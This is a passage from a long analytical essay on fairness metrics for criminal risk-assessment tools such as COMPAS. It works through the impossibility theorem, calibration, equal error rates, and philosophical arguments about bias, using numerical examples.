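One might blame the conflict on the threshold, which reduces a detailed score to two classes. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it remains without one. Their theorem covers any method of turning what is known about people into probabilities, including methods that use race or chance, and it applies to human judgement as well as to software. They consider three conditions:

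1. The scores are calibrated within groups.
2. People without the outcome have the same average score in each group (balance for the negative class).
3. People with the outcome have the same average score in each group (balance for the positive class).

The second and third conditions are versions of equal false positive and false negative rates for scores. According to the theorem, all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the available facts allow perfect prediction, meaning that people with the same facts either all have the outcome or all lack it.

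The proof needs only school algebra. Take everyone in a group who has a score of 60 per cent. By calibration, 60 per cent of them have the outcome, so their scores add up to the number of people with the outcome. The same holds at every other score. The scores of a whole group of *N* people therefore add up to *μ*, the number in the group who have the outcome. Now call the average score of people without the outcome *x* and that of people with it *y*. Under the two balance conditions, *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, so each group must satisfy

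(*N* − *μ*)*x* + *μy* = *μ*

For groups A and B in the example, this means

50*x* + 50*y* = 50

70*x* + 30*y* = 30

The first equation gives *y* = 1 − *x*. Putting that into the second gives 40*x* = 0, so *x* is 0 and *y* is 1. Everyone without a new arrest must have a score of zero and everyone with one must have a score of 100 per cent, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and other solutions would exist. For instance, a tool could give everyone the shared base rate as a score, which would meet all three conditions but wouldn't help a judge tell people apart by risk.

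The tool in the example is calibrated, so it cannot also satisfy balance. Among people without a new arrest, the average predicted risk is 44 per cent in group A and 26 per cent in group B. Among people with a new arrest, it is 56 per cent in group A and 40 per cent in group B.

Settling for approximate fairness helps only up to a point. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the three conditions nearly hold, the base rates must be nearly equal or the prediction nearly perfect. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out how much unfairness has to remain. For any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole,

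imbalance + miscalibration = MSE × [P(*G* = A | *Y* = 1) − P(*G* = A | *Y* = 0)]

MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome. The terms on the left are weighted averages of the gaps between the groups, with more weight where both groups are well represented. In the example, the MSE is 0.20. Group A makes up 62.5 per cent of the people with a new arrest and 41.7 per cent of those without, a difference of 0.208, so the total is about 0.042. This total is all imbalance because the scores are calibrated in each group.

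Suppose the developer removes the imbalance by giving all 200 people a score of 40 per cent, the overall base rate. The MSE rises to 0.24 and the total rises to 0.05. All of the total now comes from miscalibration, because the score is too low for group A and too high for group B. A repair that makes predictions worse therefore increases the total, while more accurate prediction reduces it. Bell and colleagues (2023) found empirically that they could often satisfy several metrics at once if they allowed small violations, and that this was easier with better models. Elzayn and Goldin use the link between accuracy and the total to explain this finding. However, a small total does not prove that a tool is fair, because a gap that favours one group can cancel a gap that favours the other.

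Demographic parity does not escape the conflict either. The share of a group labelled high risk is

*p* × (1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*) × FPR

If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, the shares of each group labeled high risk can match only when 1 − FNR equals FPR. The tool would then label people high risk equally often whether or not they would be arrested again, so its labels would carry no information. Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration, because a group's average calibrated score equals its base rate. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the analysis from particular combinations like these to every finite checklist of fairness criteria.

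### Ways round the theorem

Some researchers respond to these results by ranking one metric above the others, and some by relaxing the metrics until they fit together, according to *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* A third approach is to apply each metric to a different output of the tool. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, require calibration of the scores but equal error rates only of the classifications that result from them. Groups with the same base rates as before can meet both requirements:

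| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People labelled high risk (new arrests) | 50 (40) | 38 (24) |
| People labelled low risk (new arrests) | 50 (10) | 62 (6) |
| Score of everyone labelled high risk | 80% | 63% |
| Score of everyone labelled low risk | 20% | 10% |

The false positive and false negative rates are both 20 per cent in each group. After rounding, each score matches the arrest rate of the people who have it, and the same threshold of 50 per cent applies to both groups. The theorem still holds, because the average score of people without a new arrest is 32 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B.

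This works if the arrest rate in every group is at or above the threshold among people labelled high risk and below it among people labelled low risk. Whether a tool can achieve that with equal error rates depends on how informative its inputs are. Reich and Vijaykumar's algorithm finds the least harmful pair of error rates that both groups can reach, then changes the scores as little as possible to produce them. When they tried it on the Broward County data with a threshold of 54 per cent, the adjusted COMPAS scores were calibrated for both races and gave equal error rates.

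The method gives up predictive parity. "High risk" means an 80 per cent chance of a new arrest in group A and 63 per cent in group B. The method also adjusts each group's scores separately, so it needs race as an input, which most developers of crime-prediction tools avoid for legal reasons. Part of the adjustment is random, so two people of the same race with identical records can end up with different scores. The error rates are equal only at the threshold the developer planned for, or within a range around it if the developer accepts less accurate scores. If a county later moved its threshold, the error rates could become unequal.

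Philosophers have tried weakening calibration instead. Many weaker versions still conflict with equal error rates, including the requirement that each group's average score differ from its base rate by the same amount. One version that does not conflict, called Spanning, requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores the tool gives members of that group. For example, if 30 per cent of a group are rearrested but nobody in the group scores below 40 per cent, the tool fails Spanning because it overstates the group's overall risk.

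In the last table, a tool could satisfy Spanning and both balance conditions by giving everyone labelled high risk a score of 70 per cent and everyone else 15 per cent. In each group, people without a new arrest would then average 26 per cent and those with one 59 per cent. But a score of 70 per cent would understate the actual rate of new arrests among people labelled high risk in group A and overstate it in group B.

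Spanning is a weak requirement. A tool can satisfy it by giving one person in each group a score of zero and another a score of 100 per cent, whatever scores everyone else gets. Its proponents accept that it is not enough on its own and rely on equal error rates to rule out such tools. That defence seems weak to me, because a tool that assigned each person zero or 100 per cent by coin toss would satisfy Spanning and come close to equal error rates in any large population.

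An institution can also change the base rates. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who choose their behavior partly based on how an algorithm will classify them. In their design, an institution first equalizes the error rates, then adjusts the consequences of a classification, such as the size of a fine or the length of a sentence, until both groups behave alike. Base rates are then equal and the conflict disappears, but people with the same classification may face different penalties depending on their group. This would be very hard to defend in a criminal court if the groups were races. The model also assumes that people know about the classification and respond to it, which is doubtful for someone whose score depends mainly on age and past convictions.

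*What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024) argues that societies can make fairness possible over time by reducing the inequalities that feed into such decisions. If this made base rates equal, the theorem would no longer be an obstacle, but a developer who has to deliver a risk tool this year cannot bring about that change.

### What the theorem leaves open

The metric a court should care about depends on what happens to people after they are classified. The theorem does not settle that choice, and Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that they are not recommending how to resolve the conflict. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive is someone held in jail who would not have offended, and equal false negative rates for a screening test that only leads to a second look. These suggestions rest on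 moral and legal arguments, so someone can reject them and still accept the mathematics.

A judge's estimates of risk face the same constraints as a risk tool's, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer judges, although according to Carnegie Mellon University's notes, nobody typically knows a judge's error rates. Vendors also cannot use the theorem to excuse every disparity, because a badly built tool can fail all four metrics at once.

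Chouldechova's equation also can't reveal errors in the recorded base rates, because it holds whether or not they are correct. ProPublica's two-year file, for example, contained a mistake that distorted the base rate. With the corrected base rate from *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* and the same error rates, the PPV across all defendants falls from 61 to about 52 per cent, yet both sets of figures satisfy the equation.

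Unequal enforcement could mislead an analyst in the same way. Suppose 60 of the 100 people in each group reoffend, and the police arrest 50 of them in group A and 30 in group B. The recorded base rates are then 50 and 30 per cent, as in the example, and the metrics conflict. But the actual reoffending rate is 60 per cent in both groups, so the theorem does not rule out satisfying the metrics together when they are measured against actual reoffending.

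## Whether unequal error rates show racial bias

ProPublica's accusation that COMPAS is racially biased depends on a moral argument as well as a statistic. A court has no good reason to detain defendants who would stay out of trouble if released, so all such defendants have an equal claim to a low score, whatever their race. But ProPublica found that, among defendants who were not arrested again, Black people were about twice as likely as White people to be labelled high risk. If being wrongly labelled high risk is a burden, it fell more heavily on harmless Black defendants, which looks like racial bias.

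*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman 2020) makes the argument in legal terms, starting from William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. Airport screeners strike the opposite balance, because missing a terrorist is far worse than searching a harmless traveller. If juries needed proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict White defendants but only a balance of probabilities to convict Black ones, everyone would call it discrimination. Hellman argues that striking a different balance between false positives and false negatives for each race amounts to the same thing. In her words, courts should not "treat blacks like terrorists and whites like Englishmen". For COMPAS, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and 0.5 times for White defendants.

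The weak step is the inference from unequal errors to unequal standards, and Hellman herself concedes that it can mislead.

### How one standard produces unequal error rates

Suppose a court scores two groups of 200 people. Every score is correct, and everyone with a risk above 50 per cent gets a high-risk label.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a risk of 10% (new arrests) | 100 (10) | 150 (15) |
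| People with a risk of 60% (new arrests) | 100 (60) | 50 (30) |
| False positive rate | 40 of 130, or 31% | 20 of 155, or 13% |
| False negative rate | 10 of 70, or 14% | 15 of 45, or 33% |

Harmless people in group 1 are more than twice as likely to get a high-risk label, yet no one's label would change if they moved to the other group. The gap comes from the number of people at each level of risk. Write *f*(*s*) for the share of a group with score *s*, and *t* for the threshold. If the scores are correct, then

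FPR = Σ *f*(*s*)(1 − *s*) for scores above *t* ÷ Σ *f*(*s*)(1 − *s*) for all scores

For group 1 this is (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 0.20/0.65. For group 2 it is 0.10/0.775. The court chooses *t* but not *f*.

Error rates can differ between groups even when a court applies the same standard to each. How a court treats people whose risk is close to the threshold, the marginal cases, reveals its standard, but error rates also count everyone far above or below the threshold. The legal scholar Ian Ayres described this problem, called inframarginality, in 2002.

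Error rates can also match when the groups are held to different standards. The court could raise group 2's false positive rate to 31 per cent by labelling 31 of its people with a 10 per cent risk as high risk. Or it could lower group 1's rate to 13 per cent by relabelling 58 people with a 60 per cent risk as low risk, about 35 of whom would be arrested again. Either way, people with the same risk would get different labels because of their group. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that such adjustments can harm members of every group. They would usually apply one risk threshold to everyone, but they allow exceptions where a decision has wide effects beyond the person concerned.

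### Coins in two rooms

One might suspect that unequal base rates cause all the trouble, since group 1's is 35 per cent and group 2's is 22.5 per cent. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, offers a thought experiment in which the base rates are equal and the error rates still differ. His argument has five premises:

1. Each person receives a coin at random. The coins have different chances of landing heads, and each coin's label states its chance correctly.
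2. Chance also decides whether a person goes to room A or room B.
3. A predictor gives each person the number on their coin as a score, and predicts heads if the score is above 50 per cent.
4. This predictor is perfectly fair. It ignores the rooms, it uses the one relevant fact, and no other method can be expected to predict as well.
5. If a perfectly fair predictor can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion.

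Hedden then puts 20 people in each room and supposes that the coins land exactly as often as their labels imply:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People predicted heads (actual heads) | 12 with 75% coins (9) | 10 with 60% coins (6) |
| People predicted tails (actual heads) | 8 with 12.5% coins (1) | 10 with 40% coins (4) |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
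| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The predictions for Room B are wrong more often because its coins all have close to a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, which makes them harder to predict. The predictions violate ten of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden considers, including equal error rates, predictive parity and demographic parity, and satisfy only calibration within groups. He concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness.

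He does not prove that calibration is necessary for fairness, and he describes it as "just the only one left standing". He does find it plausible that calibration is necessary, because without it the same score would be different evidence about people in different groups. He also thinks calibration is probably not enough, since fairness may restrict how a tool works internally as well as its results.

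The example is contrived. If chance divided these 40 people into two rooms of 20, the odds against this exact arrangement would be about 138 billion to one. This does not weaken the argument, because one possible case is enough to show that a condition is not necessary. But it limits what the example can show about race. A person's room has no effect on which coin they have, whereas race affects where people live, how they are schooled and how often police stop them. Hedden accepts this difference. His example shows that a gap in error rates is not unfair in itself, but the cause of a particular gap may still be unfair.

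His conclusion also concerns predictions, and he allows that a fair prediction can lead to an unfair decision. Beigang's *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness* (2022) likewise treats the fairness of predictions and the fairness of decisions as separate problems. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024) go further and argue that a prediction model cannot itself be unfair, though people can use it unfairly.

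### People are not coins

*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) objects that Hedden's coins differ from defendants in a way that matters morally. Anyone can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times. Developers have to estimate a defendant's risk from what similar people did, because no one can release the same defendant a thousand times. The paper calls the coin estimate individual-based and the defendant estimate group-based. COMPAS and most other tools that use machine learning make group-based estimates.

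Their example is car insurance. One insurer sets a woman's premium from her own driving record, and another sets it from the accidents of people of her age and sex. The second insurer charges her for how strangers drive, which many philosophers think conflicts with a duty to treat people as individuals. Stronger reasons, such as preventing serious harm, can override this duty, and so can the lack of any information about the person. But even a permissible group-based prediction may have to meet extra conditions to be fair, and equal error rates could be one. Hedden's coin example would not rule this out, because the labels on the coins are individual-based.

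The objection is logically correct, since a condition can be unnecessary for predictions in general and still be necessary for one kind. But it isn't clear that the objection applies to the second version of Hedden's argument. There he starts with any behaviour, such as reoffending, and any tool that gives calibrated scores for it, and only then assigns people to rooms at random. Even if the tool had learned from thousands of other people, its error rates could differ between the rooms without the tool being unfair to anyone because of their room.

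The duty to treat people as individuals is also a poor reason to require equal error rates. If predicting from other people's conduct wrongs a defendant, it wrongs Black and White defendants alike, and a court would not undo that wrong by equalizing its error rates. In a summary of *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) accepts Hedden's argument and says only that the question remains open for most machine learning.

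### What a wrongly flagged person can complain of

Supporters of equal error rates argue on behalf of people like the harmless defendant who gets a high score. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, denies that the false positive rate gives this defendant grounds to complain of unfairness. He imagines a teacher marking papers from two discussion sections. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. In both sections, 80 per cent of the Bs she gives are correct. She gives 10 Bs in section 1, two of them wrong, and 20 in section 2, four of them wrong. So 10 per cent of the papers that deserve an A in section 1 get a B, compared with 40 per cent in section 2.

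Filbert, an A student in section 2 who got a B, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that the teacher would have marked his paper the same way in section 1, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been there. If belonging to the other group would not have helped him, he has no grounds to complain about how the groups are treated. If nobody has such grounds, the unequal rates do not make the procedure unfair.

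The reply is right if the same paper gets the same grade in either section, but Long's numbers do not guarantee that. They imply that an A is correct 90 per cent of the time in section 1 and only 60 per cent in section 2, so the grades are not equally reliable. The A students in section 2 may have written papers that looked weaker. Or the teacher may have been tired when she reached section 2, in which case Filbert would have done better in section 1. The false positive rate is 40 per cent under either explanation. Long's premise does hold when the scores are correct and there is one threshold, as in the table of groups 1 and 2, because a person's label then depends only on their own risk.

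Defenders of equal error rates can answer that Long compares the wrong people. Loi, with Anders Herlitz and Hoda Heidari, proposes that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same prospects, whatever their group. If detention is justified by a defendant's future conduct, harmless defendants of every race should face the same chance of a high-risk label, which means equal false positive rates. If detention is justified by the risk a court can estimate from the evidence, defendants with the same risk should get the same label, which means one threshold for every group.

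Long's side has the stronger argument when the scores are correct. He accepts that if officials knew which people were harmless and had to burden some of them anyway, they would owe each one an equal chance of being spared, as in a fair lottery. But a judge does not know which people are harmless, so she can equalize their chances only by treating people with the same visible risk differently.

Equalizing false positive rates can also hurt the group it is supposed to protect. Long imagines officials using COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of a new arrest. A false positive would be a person who got money without needing it. Equalizing the false positive rates would mean a higher threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would get money.

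He overstates the statistics when he writes that, with calibrated scores and one threshold, the group with the higher base rate necessarily has the higher false positive rate. Suppose half of one group has a risk of 90 per cent and half 10 per cent, while half of another has a risk of 60 per cent and half 20 per cent. The first group has the higher base rate, 50 against 40 per cent, but at a threshold of 50 per cent it has the lower false positive rate, 10 against 33 per cent. His main point still holds, because equalizing the false positive rates would require two thresholds.

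Nor does Long insist on one threshold for everyone. If a wrongful detention costs *C* and a wrongful release costs *D*, a court that wants to minimize expected harm should detain people whose risk is above

*C* / (*C* + *D*)

If wrongful detention and wrongful release do equal harm, the threshold for labelling someone high risk is 50 per cent. If wrongful detention does twice as much harm as wrongful release in group 1, that group's threshold rises to 67 per cent, and none of its members in the example would be labelled high risk. Long thinks there are many reasons to believe detention is worse for Black defendants and their communities. He adds that each further wrongful detention may do more damage where many people are already locked up needlessly. A court could therefore have good grounds to be more lenient towards Black defendants, but the grounds would be the harm of detention, not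 the gap in error rates.

### Error rates as a warning

Hellman treats unequal error ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness, but she does not claim that they are unfair in themselves. This is a weaker position than her comparison with terrorists suggests. She accepts that error rates combine people who have strong evidence against them with people who have little. If police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, a fair court would release far more of them than if police had arrested only strong suspects.

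Unequal error rates give reason to suspect two problems. One is that the data are wrong, for example because police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct. The other is what Hellman calls compounding injustice, which can happen even when the data are accurate. Suppose Black defendants left school early because their schools were bad, and leaving school early predicts reoffending. A tool that uses education then rates them as higher risk because of that injustice, which adds a second one. Hellman makes the same point about a parole board that holds it against prisoners that they were abused as children.

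In *Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher extends this approach to all the statistical criteria. He argues that counterexamples show none of them is necessary or sufficient for fairness, but that passing or failing one can still be evidence about whether a model is fair. Hedden's conclusion is compatible with this too.

An observation is evidence of bias only if it is more likely with bias than without it. Unequal error rates are likely either way, because groups rarely have identical distributions of risk. In the example with correct scores and one threshold, Hellman's ratio is 2.2 for group 1 and 0.4 for group 2, a wider gap than COMPAS had. An analyst could compare each group's actual error rates with those that calibrated scores would produce, but any difference would be a sign of miscalibration, which the analyst could check directly.

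Hellman is right that both suspicions deserve investigation. But a gap in recorded base rates is already a reason to investigate them, and the error ratio adds little beyond showing which group is harmed if either suspicion is correct.

### Whether fairness requires calibration

Long gives the clearest argument that equal predictive accuracy matters to fairness, at least where errors are equally harmful in each group. Imagine that a COMPAS score of 8 meant an 80 per cent chance of a new arrest for White defendants and a 60 per cent chance for Black defendants. If a judge detained everyone with an 8, 20 per cent of the White defendants and 40 per cent of the Black defendants she detained would not have been arrested again if released. She would in effect be using a lower threshold for Black defendants without knowing it. The example also answers Hellman's claim that equal predictive accuracy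 matters to what a judge should believe but not to how she should act, because a false belief about risk changes whom she detains.

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, denies that calibration is necessary. In his example, 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Because of past sexism, 180 of the men are qualified and only 20 of the women. A hiring committee correctly judges 90 per cent of qualified applicants and 90 per cent of unqualified ones, whatever their sex, so its error rates are equal. It would also pass a common test for discrimination, in which researchers send employers identical applications under male and female names. But 84 per cent of the 194 men it calls qualified actually are, compared with 27 per cent of the 66 women.

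Most people would not say that this committee is biased against men. Lippert-Rasmussen finds no relevant difference between hiring and sentencing, so he concludes that a lack of calibration need not be unfair in sentencing either. He also uses Long's argument against him. An unqualified man has the same 10 per cent chance of being hired as an unqualified woman, so if the committee rejects him, he has no reason to wish he were a woman.

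To calibrate its verdicts, the committee would have to count being a woman against an applicant. Hedden describes the same conflict with unlabelled coins. If every coin in room A has a 10 per cent chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 30 per cent chance, a predictor can be calibrated only if it takes each coin's room into account. Hedden would be inclined to use the rooms. Lippert-Rasmussen would rather give up calibration, but only where its absence reflects different base rates. When a committee or a tool has equal error rates, its positive labels understate the likelihood of the predicted outcome in the group with the higher base rate, as they do for the men here. The exception would therefore not cover a tool that overstates that group's risk.

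Loi and Heitz (2021), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, think the answer depends on who uses the score and whom it can harm. In one of their cases, a film service tells Ann and Bob how likely they are to enjoy each film. A good film is worth 1 to them, a bad one −1 and not watching 0, so each should watch whenever the chance is above 50 per cent. The scores are calibrated for women but not for men, so Bob will watch films he should skip and skip others he should watch, leaving him worse off because he is a man. Equal error rates would not prevent this, because men's mistakes might involve films they had a 10 per cent chance of liking, while women's might involve films with a 40 per cent chance.

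In Loi and Heitz's other case, a judge uses high-risk and low-risk labels to decide on parole for men and women. They count one unit of harm whenever the judge holds someone who would not have reoffended, and none otherwise. If the false positive rates are equal, men and women who would not have reoffended suffer the same harm on average, even though the labels are not calibrated. Loi and Heitz conclude that fairness requires calibration in the first case but not in the second.

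The second result depends on averaging over harmless people only. In the example, the court wrongly labelled 20 per cent of everyone in group 1 as high risk. If it raised group 2's false positive rate to match group 1's, it would wrongly label 24 per cent of everyone in group 2, so group 2 would suffer more harm per person. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that other ways of counting harm might lead to other requirements, but their cases show that neither calibration nor equal error rates is the right test of fairness in every situation.

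The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed a different test, base rate tracking, in 2022. This weaker version of calibration requires each group's average score to differ from its base rate by the same amount. Hedden's rooms pass, because both averages and both base rates are 50 per cent. Groups 1 and 2 also pass, with averages of 35 and 22.5 per cent. The test would detect a tool that exaggerated the difference between two groups, which is a plausible form of racial bias. But it compares only averages, so a tool could swap the scores of the safest and most dangerous people within a group and still pass, provided the average stayed the same.

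### When the scores are wrong

Hedden and Long both assume that scores equal the true chance of the event that matters. A tool trained on arrests may not produce such scores. Suppose that in each of groups 1 and 2, 100 people have a 10 per cent chance of reoffending and 100 have a 60 per cent chance. Every new crime leads to an arrest, except that police rarely patrol where 50 of the riskier people in group 2 live. Those 50 have a 60 per cent chance of reoffending but only a 10 per cent chance of a new arrest, so the tool gives them a score of 10 per cent.

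| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, counting new arrests | 31% | 13% |
| False positive rate, counting new crimes | 31% | 15% |
| False negative rate, counting new arrests | 14% | 33% |
| False negative rate, counting new crimes | 14% | 57% |

Now the court applies unequal standards. It labels as high risk everyone in group 1 who has a 60 per cent chance of reoffending, but only half of the people in group 2 with the same chance. Yet the arrest data are identical to those in the original example, where the scores were correct and the court applied the same standard to both groups. Both examples have unequal error rates and scores that are perfectly calibrated to arrests, but only this one involves bias.

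Long accepts that this may be the situation with COMPAS. If judges read its scores as the chance of reoffending, and police arrest Black people more readily, the scores are miscalibrated for the judges' purpose and need correcting. But equalizing the false positive rates would correct them poorly. If the court labeled 31 more people in group 2 high-risk, it would have to pick them from 150 people with the same score, so only about 10 of the 31 would be among the 50 whose risk the tool had missed.

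Hellman's warning is strongest here, because biased records are one of the things she wants courts to look for. But unequal enforcement does not always produce unequal error rates. If a group offends less than others but is policed more heavily, its arrest records can look the same as everyone else's. Its recorded error rates can then match theirs too, and courts relying on her test would have no reason to look further.

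## Whether passing a fairness metric shows that a score is free of bias

A racially biased score can predict equally well for Black and white defendants, and someone who wants to discriminate can make sure that it does. So when defenders of COMPAS answered ProPublica by pointing to equal prediction, they did not show that the score was free of racial bias.

### Discriminating with calibrated scores

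Corbett-Davies and Goel use redlining to show how little calibration guarantees. Redlining was the now-illegal practice of American banks refusing loans to people because of the neighbourhood they lived in. In their example, a bank scores applicants by zip code alone and ignores their income and credit history. If Black and White applicants from the same zip code default equally often, the scores are calibrated by race. The bank can then refuse loans in the high-risk areas where most of its Black applicants live, and so turn down nearly all of them, including those who would have repaid.

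A court could do the same. Suppose it detains everyone with a score above 30 per cent. Suppose also that 60 per cent of defendants with a criminal record reoffend and 10 per cent of those without one do, whatever their race or address.

| | Eastside | Westside |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants with a record (reoffend) | 200 (120) | 20 (12) |
| Black defendants without a record (reoffend) | 200 (20) | 80 (8) |
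| White defendants with a record (reoffend) | 50 (30) | 80 (48) |
| White defendants without a record (reoffend) | 50 (5) | 320 (32) |
| Share of Black defendants who reoffend | 35% | 20% |
| Share of White defendants who reoffend | 35% | 20% |

A tool that uses criminal records leads the court to detain 220 of the 500 Black defendants and 130 of the 500 White ones. A tool that uses only addresses gives everyone in Eastside a score of 35 per cent and everyone in Westside 20 per cent. The court then detains everyone in Eastside, 400 Black and 100 White defendants, including 200 Black defendants whose risk is only 10 per cent. It releases everyone in Westside, including 80 White defendants whose risk is 60 per cent.

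The address scores are perfectly calibrated by race and satisfy predictive parity. They are also bad for public safety, because the court detains 150 more people than it would with the tool that uses criminal records, but 35 fewer people who would have reoffended. An auditor cannot tell which kind of tool the court has from a suspicious gap in false positive rates alone, because both tools have a gap. The rates are 76 per cent for Black defendants and 17 per cent for White defendants with the address scores, and 26 and 14 per cent with the tool that uses criminal records.

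A designer can also discard information about the group they want to favour. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Goel and co-authors, 2017) gives a hypothetical example in which an official wants to release every White defendant while detaining anyone, of either race, who scores above 30 per cent. In both races, 20 per cent of defendants reoffend. The official uses criminal history to sort Black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 per cent, but gives every White defendant a score of 20 per cent. The scores are calibrated for both races, but only Black defendants score above the threshold.

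COMPAS passes the same test. Among Broward County defendants with a score of 7, 60 per cent of White people and 61 per cent of Black people were arrested again. The paper reports no evidence that any organisation has deliberately left out relevant information, but warns that carelessness can have the same effect. A standard statistical model built for the paper predicted violent reoffending slightly better than COMPAS, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73, though part of the improvement may come from fitting the model to local data.

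A developer could also build the redlining tool while trying to avoid bias. In the example, 44 per cent of Black defendants and 26 per cent of White defendants have a criminal record. If the developer dropped criminal records because they correlate with race, but kept addresses, the result would be the redlining tool.

### Passing the other metrics

Equal error rates don't prove that a score is free of bias either. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of violent reoffending in Broward County and found a higher false positive rate for Black defendants at a threshold of 25 per cent. They then merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants into larger and larger groups and gave everyone in each group the group's average score. The false positive rates became equal only when the scores for Black defendants were barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.57 instead of 0.76. The Black defendants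 above the threshold were then no longer the riskiest ones.

Harsher policing can also lower a group's false positive rate, as Corbett-Davies and Goel point out. Suppose a court detains 30 of the 100 Black defendants who would not reoffend. The police then start arresting more Black people for minor drug offences, including 100 who would not reoffend, and the court releases those 100. The false positive rate falls from 30 to 15 per cent, although the court treats nobody better and 100 more people have been arrested.

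A score can satisfy predictive parity even if the threshold for "high risk" differs between groups. Suppose the threshold is a 40 per cent risk of reoffending in group 1, where half of the people labelled high risk have a risk of 40 per cent and half have a risk of 80 per cent. In group 2 the threshold is 60 per cent, and everyone labelled high risk has a risk of exactly 60 per cent. Predictive parity holds because, in each group, 60 per cent of the people labelled high risk reoffend. Yet someone with a risk of 50 per cent would be labelled high risk in group 1 but not in group 2.

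### What a calibrated score means for one person

Even when nobody is trying to discriminate, calibration may guarantee less than its supporters think. Much of its appeal comes from the idea that a calibrated score means the same thing whoever receives it, which is one of Hedden's reasons for taking calibration seriously. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, the philosopher Lily Hu (2024) calls this idea the "Same Meaning picture" and argues that it is false. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them but not others.

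In her example, Emily is a 20-year-old White woman with a score of 8 from a tool that is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. Her probability of having the predicted outcome depends on which group one puts her in:

| People with a score of 8 | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| People aged 20 | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and they have no agreed solution. Using the most specific group fails because enough details about Emily, such as her address, job and medical history, would make her its only member, leaving no one else to estimate her risk from.

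COMPAS has the same problem. Black and White defendants who score 7 are rearrested at nearly the same rate, but Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than half of the women with that score reoffended, compared with more than 60 per cent of the men. A White woman who scores 7 therefore has an estimated risk of 60 per cent based on the rate for White defendants with that score, but under 50 per cent based on the rate for women.

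Calibrating the score for more groups helps, but only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group. Hu points out that if a tool makes mistakes, the people it gets wrong can be defined as a group, and the score will not be calibrated for that group. *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment* (Stewart 2022) proves the general result. For example, in a group that contains only Emily, the share of people with the outcome is either zero or 100 per cent, so her score must equal that share to be calibrated.

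Even if calibration for every possible group has to hold only to within 10 percentage points, everyone who will have the outcome needs a score of at least 90 per cent, and everyone else needs a score of at most 10 per cent. Most tools also cannot have equal error rates for every possible group. Stewart shows that a tool that does must give the same score to everyone with the same outcome, so it either perfectly separates people who will have the outcome from those who won't, or gives everybody the same score.

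A defender of calibration can reply that it was only meant to compare groups on average. Hu thinks that a guarantee about group averages is "cold comfort" to the individuals who receive the scores. Hedden makes the stronger claim that miscalibration by race seems to treat people differently because of their race. Hu answers that statistics alone cannot show this. Emily's score may be wrong, but no one can tell from the figures whether that is because she is White, because she is a woman or because she is 20.

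Hu's argument succeeds against the claim about individuals, but a judge can still learn something from calibration by race. If a judge knows only a defendant's calibrated score, learning the defendant's race gives no further information about risk. This guarantee is narrow, but it is relevant to an accusation of racial bias. Hu leaves open that calibration may matter for reasons other than what scores mean, such as helping to find other kinds of unfairness.

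### Intersecting groups

The guarantee can fail once the judge also learns the defendant's sex. Suppose 400 people have a score of 60 per cent:

| People with a score of 60% (reoffend) | Black | White | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 100 (40) | 100 (80) | 200 (120) |
| Men | 100 (80) | 100 (40) | 200 (120) |
| Total | 200 (120) | 200 (120) | 400 (240) |

The score is calibrated for Black people, White people, women and men. But it overstates Black women's risk by 20 percentage points and understates Black men's by the same amount. Stewart constructs a similar case with only seven people, and shows that error rates can also be equal across races and across sexes but differ across combinations of the two.

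American courts have faced a version of this problem. Stewart recalls a case that the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made famous, in which five Black women sued General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs when it laid off workers by seniority. The court let the women claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It found no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired women before 1964, even though none of them were Black.

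Testing the combinations solves this problem. A score that is calibrated for all four combinations of race and sex is also calibrated for each race and each sex. But each added yes-or-no trait doubles the number of groups, so ten traits produce 1,024. If an analyst divided the 40,293 people in the 2024 review of PATTERN equally among those groups, each would have about 39 people, and checking calibration would require dividing them again by score.

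### Multicalibration

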